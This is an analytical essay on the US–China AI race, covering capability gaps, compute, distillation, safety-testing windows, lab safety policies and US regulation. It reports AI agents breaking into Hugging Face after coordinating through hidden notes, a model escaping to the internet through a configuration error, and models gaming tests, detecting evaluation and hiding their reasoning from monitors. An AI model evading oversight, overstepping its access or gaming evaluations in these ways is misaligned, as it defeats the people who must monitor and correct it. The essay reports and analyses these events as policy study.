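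The gap looked smaller by the summer. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to an American model from December 2025, about six months behind, and similar in cybersecurity to one from February 2026, about four months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, used an index that combines many benchmarks and found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have averaged four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, so this is also a rough guide to the national gap.

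Some of the disagreement comes from how people convert scores into months. Suppose a Chinese model comes out in June and scores between an American model from December and a better one from March. Matching it to the December model gives a lag of six months, and matching it to the March model gives three. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's releases and measure the distance between the lines.

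The gap looks small in percentage terms, but percentages are a poor measure of how much time separates the two countries. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed" in the spring, with the best American model 2.7 percent ahead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. The size of the gap also depends on the test used. In CAISI's evaluation, the same two models were six points apart on one test and 34 on another.

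By early December the gap had widened to 18 points on the index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. In January the gap had been four points, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Part of the increase comes from a change to the index, which now gives more weight to private questions and complex agent tasks, where Chinese models are weaker. New models explain another part. Huxiu reports that the best American score rose by seven points in little more than a month, while the best Chinese score rose by one.

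All of these estimates compare released models, but a laboratory may keep a stronger one unreleased for months. A worried government would most want to know about those unreleased models.

### How much compute each country has

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2025) put the American advantage in compute at ten to one, measured by the total calculations per second that each country's chips can perform. He also cited the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which projected that without smuggling the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China during 2026. That ratio would fall to ten if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and to about two if Washington also allowed Nvidia to sell China its better chips.

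These ratios measure different things. Some compare the chips each country already owns, and others compare the chips each adds in a year, a number that changes much faster when policy changes. Comparing companies gives a different ratio. Huxiu cites one calculation that gives a leading American developer the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times what DeepSeek has.

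Counting chips inside China also leaves out the ones Chinese companies rent abroad. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, usually has a major release every six months. It expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Moonshot is right, counting only the chips inside China understates the computing power it has been able to use.

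Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. The measured gap between models is about half a year, so Chinese developers are making up much of the difference in some other way. He doubts that they train more efficiently than the Americans, and thinks that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other, or that the other steals them.

### Distillation and the accusations of September 2026

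Advances can spread through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This spares the developer much of the expensive trial and error that went into the stronger model. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service when the purpose is to build a competitor.

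On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is one, but that defense doesn't address the complaint about terms of service.

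The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because companies keep their training data private.

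When British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, it did not take full control of the target program in any of 41 hacking exercises, while the best American models did so in about 20 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with such attacks, so they would give a copier few good examples to learn from. But GLM-5.2 came closer to the American frontier in cybersecurity than it did overall, the opposite of what we would expect from this explanation.

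In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation, and a new American rule limited Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the two measures are delaying Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index grew at around the same time. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. This evidence fits both the American official's view and the view that compute matters most, because the two restrictions arrived almost together. A slowdown in 2027 at a company that kept its compute and lost only its access to American models would be better evidence for the official's view.

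### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

A small gap between the United States and China doesn't show that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI. His account fits the AI+ Initiative's focus on spreading AI through industry.

Alexander describes the Chinese plan as "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chips, accept models one or two years behind the American ones in the meantime, and try to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything would be unlikely to accept that lag. Alexander says he learned most of this from personal conversations, and he makes an exception for DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng.

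The two countries' behaviour also supports this view. Rendall and colleagues observe that neither has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. DeepSeek and Z.ai let anyone download V4 and GLM-5.2, which would be strange for Beijing to allow if it considered them steps towards a decisive weapon. Washington hasn't acted consistently as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China.

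Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), traces the claim that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "almost entirely" to people and organisations associated with the United States. With Lu, Snell and Hashim, he examines the role of technology companies in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), whose subtitle calls them "power brokers" in the race. Rendall and colleagues, who rely on both works, add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. AI companies know far more than officials about what the next models can do, so officials are poorly placed to correct such exaggeration.

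There is still a serious case that the race is real, and its best version doesn't depend on Beijing's stated aims. China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence, as Chan also testified. China's leading companies are months behind their American rivals, and several of their founders want AGI. If the government also decided to pursue AGI, it would start close to the frontier, and Washington might not notice for some time. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, predicts that the contest over AI will shape the balance of power for decades, though it acknowledges that the two countries' strategies differ.

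Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument in September 2026. He wrote that if Chinese projects took the lead, they would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided disaster, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. He therefore wants democracies to slow down only as much as their lead allows.

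The education writer Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes this passage and agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that "lead" is too vague a word for how heavily Amodei relies on it. Drones need minerals, factories and trained crews as well as software, and one country could have the best model while the other has the better robots. He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them.

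On balance, the public evidence suggests that the United States and China are competing closely, with partly different goals. It doesn't support the claim that Beijing is racing to superintelligence. The case for vigilance still holds because it depends on what China could do rather than on what it has announced.

### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States should avoid provoking a race, which would risk defeat, war and loss of control over AI.

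Defeat is the simplest. At most one country can arrive first, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States.

War could come about in several ways. A race would speed up military AI and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A state losing ground might let machines decide on nuclear launches, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Because AI is so hard to measure, both sides might believe they would win a war. The gravest possibility is a preventive attack by a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage soon. Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this: leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, both countries have nuclear weapons, and strikes on data centres or cyberattacks might not work. They consider an attack most likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds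 to the danger because it makes many of the chips and is already a possible cause of war.

Unlike earlier arms races, an AI race carries a risk of losing control of the technology itself. Officials who think defeat is as bad as catastrophe may "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control", as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put it. Careful developers can't remove this risk by themselves, because when many projects each judge what is safe, the one with the lowest standards may determine the outcome for everyone. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. A system that appears aligned could also be dangerous if it makes governments complacent.

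The danger of defeat is a weak argument for restraint, because a country that doesn't race can also end up second. That argument works only if China would not race unless the United States did, so it depends heavily on the evidence about China's aims. The danger of losing control doesn't depend on that evidence, but if China is already racing, that danger is more a reason to seek an agreement than a reason for the United States to slow down alone. Rendall and colleagues also recommend alignment research that any country can do and share, because no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence.

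Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded from the same danger in 2024 that the United States should instead race hard, so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead and spend the time on alignment. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current administration would use the lead that way. Whether the lead would be enough depends on how long the safety work takes.

### What safety rules would cost

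Alexander's estimate covers the rules American legislators were discussing in 2025, chiefly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These rules would require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report alarming results to the government.

He starts with METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar testing, and puts their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. A company would pay higher salaries, so he budgets $25 million for its testing. He guesses that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, which makes testing a thousandth of the total at most. People who work at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the real figure to about 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for possible later demands, such as outside audits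 and chips that report their location. With costs 2 percent higher, an American developer that could have trained a model ten times as big as China's best could train one 9.8 times as big.

His own exchange rate turns this into time. If a tenfold advantage is worth 12 to 24 months, and each further multiplication of compute buys the same amount of time, then a cost increase of 2 percent loses 12 to 24 months times the base-10 logarithm of 1.02. At the upper end that is 24 × 0.0086, or 0.21 months, which is about six days. The same formula gives the cost of heavier burdens, which Alexander did not set out to price:

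| Burden on American developers | Compute advantage left | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Costs rise by 2 percent | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| Costs rise by 10 percent | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| A quarter of compute moves to safety research | 7.5 times | 1.5 to 3 months |
| Half of compute moves to safety research | 5 times | 3.6 to 7.2 months |
| Development stops for six months while China continues | 10 times | 6 months |

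Even if Alexander's estimate is off by a factor of five, the testing and disclosure rules would delay the leader by a month or less, which is noticeable but not decisive against a lead of four to eight months. The measures in the lower rows, such as moving half of compute to safety or pausing alone for six months, could use up most or all of the measured lead. Competition with China is therefore a much better argument against a long pause by one country than against SB 53.

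Alexander priced tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking infrastructure or helping to make biological weapons. Nobody knows what an adequate test of alignment would cost, so the 2 percent estimate doesn't cover all of alignment oversight.

Spending on safety is also a poor measure of the delay it causes. A mandatory 90-day review before release would use little compute but could delay a finished model by the full 90 days. The lead would probably shrink by less than that, since the company could keep training its next model during the review. If Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation, they would also have to wait for the new model.

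Alexander supports the safety movement, and some of his case is advocacy, but his comparison with chip sales is hard to dismiss. According to Institute for Progress figures, allowing exports of advanced chips could cut the American advantage in new compute from at least tenfold to about twofold. If that ratio lasted, the United States would lose eight to 17 months of its lead, by Alexander's conversion of compute into time. David Sacks cited the race with China to oppose safety rules while working to loosen the chip controls.

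Alexander also thinks safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Moderate rules might also prevent a small disaster that would frighten the government into much stricter ones. He doesn't estimate the size of these benefits, but they wouldn't have to be large to outweigh a delay of a few days.

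## Less time for testing and alignment research

A few extra days of testing would barely reduce the United States' lead, but testers say they are getting less time with new models. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some said they had days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. The harm depends on which parts of the work they have to leave out.

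### What testers do with their time

Outside testers can't start until the developer gives them access. They often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it, so they may get less done than the length of the testing period suggests. If a test needs 1,000 runs and the cap allows 100 a day, they can finish only half of it in five days.

Tests that are hard enough for the best models are also expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder test, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

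Next, testers have to get the model to do its best, which they call elicitation. A model that is able to do a task may still fail it because it has poor tools or because its training makes it refuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on catastrophic risks, therefore calls for testing with the most capable settings, the best supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses, which the company may have to make specially. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Hurried elicitation lowers the result further, which makes the model look less capable, and so safer, than it is.

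Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to detect when they are being evaluated. Testers who suspect this have to read through what the model did, make the test look more like ordinary work and run it again. When they find a fault, the developer has to fix it and the testers have to test the model again, because the fix may have failed or caused a new problem.

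### What gets dropped first

When time is short, developers are most likely to keep automated tests. OpenAI's framework requires these tests for every model it covers, but "deep dives" happen only if an internal committee asks for them. Deep dives include attempts by human experts to provoke dangerous behaviour, laboratory studies and assessments by outside evaluators. OpenAI said it relies on automation partly because of its release schedule. Reasoning models can gain new abilities with less training than earlier models needed, so the company releases better models more often.

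In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between the comprehensive assessments required by its own policy from three months to six. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. Anthropic had a motive to say this because it was justifying a looser deadline, but the change log is a rare first-hand account of what a hurried team leaves out.

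Short testing periods probably hurt alignment testing more than capability testing. A program can check whether a model broke into a server, but finding out whether the model would behave the same way if it thought nobody was watching requires a person with time to investigate, and often a method that doesn't exist yet.

### The evidence that testing windows have shrunk

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests to days, and that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts six months of testing for GPT-4 in 2023 with days, sometimes less than a week, for newer models. One current tester called this reckless.

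OpenAI's own account of testing GPT-4o, which it released in 2024, fits the earlier pattern. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* records that OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside "red teamers", people who try to make a model misbehave, and gave them access to successive versions for several months before release.

OpenAI's announcements about its Astra model provide a timeline that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and released the model two days later.

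| Model | Time | What the figure measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Six months | Safety testing | Press report |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Several months | Red teamers' access to successive versions | OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI models, early 2025 | Days | Time for staff and outside groups to run evaluations | Eight unnamed people |
| Unnamed models, 2026 | Days, formerly weeks | Testers' time before release | Testers' statements to Axios |
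| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 27 days | First public warning to release | Dates of announcements |

The apparent fall across the first four rows doesn't establish a trend, because each figure measures something different and most of them concern one company. The reports of short testing windows also come from people with a complaint, while testers who have enough time rarely contact journalists. Establishing a trend would require a consistent count of the days each evaluator had with each model. It would also require some measure of how much testers got done, since automation can fit more work into a week. Still, the testimony makes it likely that some testers in 2025 and 2026 had too little time to be thorough.

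### What company policies allow when a rival moves ahead

Two companies have also written their rivals' behaviour into their safety rules. The "marginal risk" clause in OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company lower the safeguards it requires of itself in an area if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that a careless release by someone else makes the world more dangerous and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve.

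These conditions do limit OpenAI, but the last one ties its minimum safeguards to those of the least careful company near the frontier. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 8 on some scale and the rival's scored 2, OpenAI could lower its own to anything above 2 and still meet this condition. The condition about overall risk is stricter, though it becomes easier to meet once the rival's release has raised the danger. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

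Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its safety policy dropped a commitment to pause training. The original policy, which PC Gamer quotes, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrow its ability to follow its safety procedures. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and also mentioned the lack of effective regulation.

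Anthropic argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. So the company gave up its promise because it anticipated a race to the bottom, not because of a particular rival's conduct.

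Under version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends to the whole industry and won't promise to do alone. Its remaining promises to delay apply to models that can automate AI research, and they depend on its rivals:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
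- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
- If a careless competitor is close behind, it makes no promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic is behaving much like the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*, whose caution is limited by the size of its lead. Anthropic's promise is weakest in a close race against a careless rival, when it is most tempted to cut testing. As a check, if the company decides to go ahead largely because other developers pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

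A Chinese release would count the same as any other under both companies' provisions. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the release of a powerful Chinese one could meet the first test in OpenAI's clause. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors would also require strong evidence about the precautions of any Chinese developer at the frontier, and that evidence will be hard to get.

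### OpenAI stops twice

Both policies assume that a developer puts itself at a serious disadvantage if it stops while others continue. OpenAI still stopped part of its work in the summer of 2026.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also got into four other services. OpenAI staff later said at a security conference that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. The company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which models could use tools.

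Immediately after the incident, OpenAI halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, then decided case by case which ones could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Smaller runs and product work continued. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

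OpenAI wrote that its new security rules had caused "great cost and delays" to research. It estimated that its expanded monitoring would add about 20 percent to the compute used by the monitored work. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the run unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. This pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

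Even if all progress had stopped during the two training pauses, OpenAI would have lost 25 days, a small part of its four-to-eight-month lead over Chinese rivals. The delay is a bigger risk against Anthropic. Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI stopped while its closest competitor kept going, which is good evidence that competition doesn't always keep a company from pausing.

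There are reasons not to read too much into this two-week pause. OpenAI's framework already required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, so the company was partly keeping an earlier promise. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. OpenAI also used the time mainly to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. This work is necessary, but it contains a misaligned model without aligning it. Nobody has yet tested whether a company would stop for the months or years that alignment research might need.

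The break-in also suggests that testing just before release comes too late. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote after the incident that a capable misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would give testers more say over development, but they would have to finish part of their work while expensive chips sat idle.

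### Pachocki's warning

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

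Pachocki's technical reasons concern OpenAI's main way of checking its models, which he reports is becoming less reliable. The company reads the reasoning that models write out while working on a problem, and tries not to reward or punish that text in training so that they have no incentive to hide anything in it. But he says models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that the company does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it down. If he is right, the same two weeks of testing will give less assurance with each new generation.

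Pachocki also gives reasons why slowing down might help less than one would hope. Progress on alignment has often depended on progress in AI generally. For example, nobody could monitor a model's written reasoning before reasoning models existed. He thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them as a defence against other AI. These are serious objections to stopping all research, but weaker ones to a pause in scaling, because researchers could keep studying existing models, and there is still plenty about them that they don't understand.

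He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, even though he doubts that greatly speeding up the field is the right collective choice. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York legislator Alex Bores criticizes OpenAI for working to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

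### Where the shortage of time comes from

The 2025 cuts seem to have been mainly commercial. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI as the competitors OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of, and all three are American. The Financial Times report came less than three months after DeepSeek released R1, so Chinese competition may have added to the hurry, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and described the danger as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, which are also both American.

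Frequent releases would shorten testing windows even without a rival. A team with 26 weeks of testing time a year can give 13 weeks each to two models, or about two weeks each to twelve. The cost of good tests makes this worse, and rivalry between states raises that cost slightly because governments that buy undisclosed software flaws push up the price testers pay for them.

Chan says testing windows are short, access is limited and tests are expensive because developers let evaluators in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. That makes it hard for an evaluator to insist on another month. A law could guarantee the time, and rivalry with China probably matters most as an obstacle to passing one. Trump cited the American lead when he called off the signing of even a voluntary scheme in May. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause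 "because the Chinese won't pause", as Axios reported.

Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes. Gan's model divides up the causes of racing but leaves out foreign rivals, so it doesn't settle the question. The evidence suggests that commercial competition explains most of the day-to-day rush, while rivalry between states helps explain why no federal law limits it. The role of state rivalry is less certain, because China may be only a pretext, as it may have been in May.

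## How governments' security aims shape rules for AI laboratories

Opponents of a federal testing law often argue that safety rules slow down the country that adopts them and let its rival win, and that argument has shaped American policy since January 2025. But in the summer of 2026 the US government, also citing national security, forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models for more than two weeks and got OpenAI to delay its own.

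### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the argument against rules the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that each month gained by moving faster helps national security more than oversight could by reducing risk. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry, and in the same speech accused authoritarian regimes of using stolen AI to strengthen their militaries. A month later, in advice to the White House on its AI plans, OpenAI described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

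Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts national security as the goal but disputes that deregulation serves it. That claim depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that the lead deregulation creates will last, that rules slow innovation, and that a country that races ahead without safeguards ends up safer.

Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead is that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. But a percentage gap is a poor guide to how many months one side is ahead, and on one index the gap has since grown. He would find it harder to answer people who expect AI to begin rapidly improving itself, since they can say that a lead of a few months would be enough if it came at the right moment. His point works better against people who picture the race as a long commercial and military contest.

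He bases his view of the effects of rules largely on environmental regulation, where a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small. Polluting factories are a loose analogy for AI laboratories, but Scott Alexander's estimate that testing and disclosure rules would shorten the United States' lead by days also suggests a small effect. Neither the review nor the estimate supports a claim about long pauses.

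Abiri disputes the third assumption, arguing that deregulation makes it easier to use AI for cyberattacks and disinformation now and for biological weapons later, and that in the long run it guarantees countries will deploy AGI they can't control. "Guarantees" is too strong, since companies can and do test their models without being legally required to. But a country that wins the race is still at risk from its own models if they are misaligned, and the Regulation Sacrifice doesn't address this risk.

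### Federal policy in 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report any training run above 10²⁶ calculations and share the results of their safety tests. The order did not let the government block a release. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another that set the goal of sustaining American "global AI dominance" and told agencies to undo any actions they had taken under Biden's order that conflicted with that goal.

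China was only one reason for the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* says the order also covered privacy, algorithmic discrimination and job disruption. Republicans had objected to much of that. Repealing the whole order ended the reporting requirement for large training runs too.

The security aims of the July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, weigh against binding rules but favour some of the research that alignment oversight needs. The plan directs agencies that fund AI projects to consider whether a state's rules might get in the way, and to limit funding if so. It also recommends research into understanding models' internal workings and controlling them, on the ground that the military can't easily rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. CAISI is to evaluate frontier models for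 national security risks.

State laws were the main remaining source of binding rules. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. According to Abiri, its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to remove it, mainly wanted to preserve state laws protecting children and performers, a concern that had little to do with alignment.

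In December 2025, after another attempt in Congress to override state AI laws had failed that autumn, Trump signed an executive order against those his administration considered too burdensome. According to the order, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win the AI race. The order set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states and threatened to withhold some of their broadband funding. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the laws remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

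### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with stricter requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks of using their models internally. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

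SB 53 also deals directly with alignment. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Before 2026, a company that discovered such behaviour could have kept it to itself.

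New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028. No other state had required such audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits matter because under SB 53 the public learns about a developer's safety work mostly from the developer.

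These laws don't protect testers from being rushed. SB 53 sets no minimum testing time and doesn't require a developer to get anyone's approval before releasing a model. A company could publish a framework that allows five days of testing, follow it, and still comply.

### Voluntary testing and the White House Accord

The federal government returned to testing in June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order whose signing he had called off in May. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the draft proposed a 90-day window for government review before release, and that the signed version cut it to 30 days after industry objected. Participation is voluntary. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute and campaigns for binding rules, told CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, that the order was an important step, but that the government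 needed the power to block releases that posed an unacceptable risk to national security.

In early August, officials went through the resulting framework with leading developers. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that companies can submit a model for testing up to 30 days before release, and that the threshold for which models qualify is classified. The government has also kept the rulebook private, which smaller laboratories dislike (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model that stays just under the threshold, but it also prevents outside researchers from knowing whether the tests cover alignment.

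The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026, does mention alignment. ("Super Intelligence" is the name the US government now uses for AI in general.) The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of controls that it asks developers of frontier models to set up:

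- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

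The Accord's text covers more of alignment oversight than the June order does. It starts during training, a stage at which the July break-in showed that a model can already do damage, and it includes an outside audit, which California doesn't require. But the Accord has no legal force. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalties in it and no duty to publish an audit's findings, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators. An evaluator who depends on the company for future work has the same reason to avoid displeasing it as the testers who complained to Axios in July. The Accord also doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan expects it to slow the race very little.

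Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed the agreement but called it only "a start". A Newsweek commentary, as summarised by Newsroom America, argues that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI.

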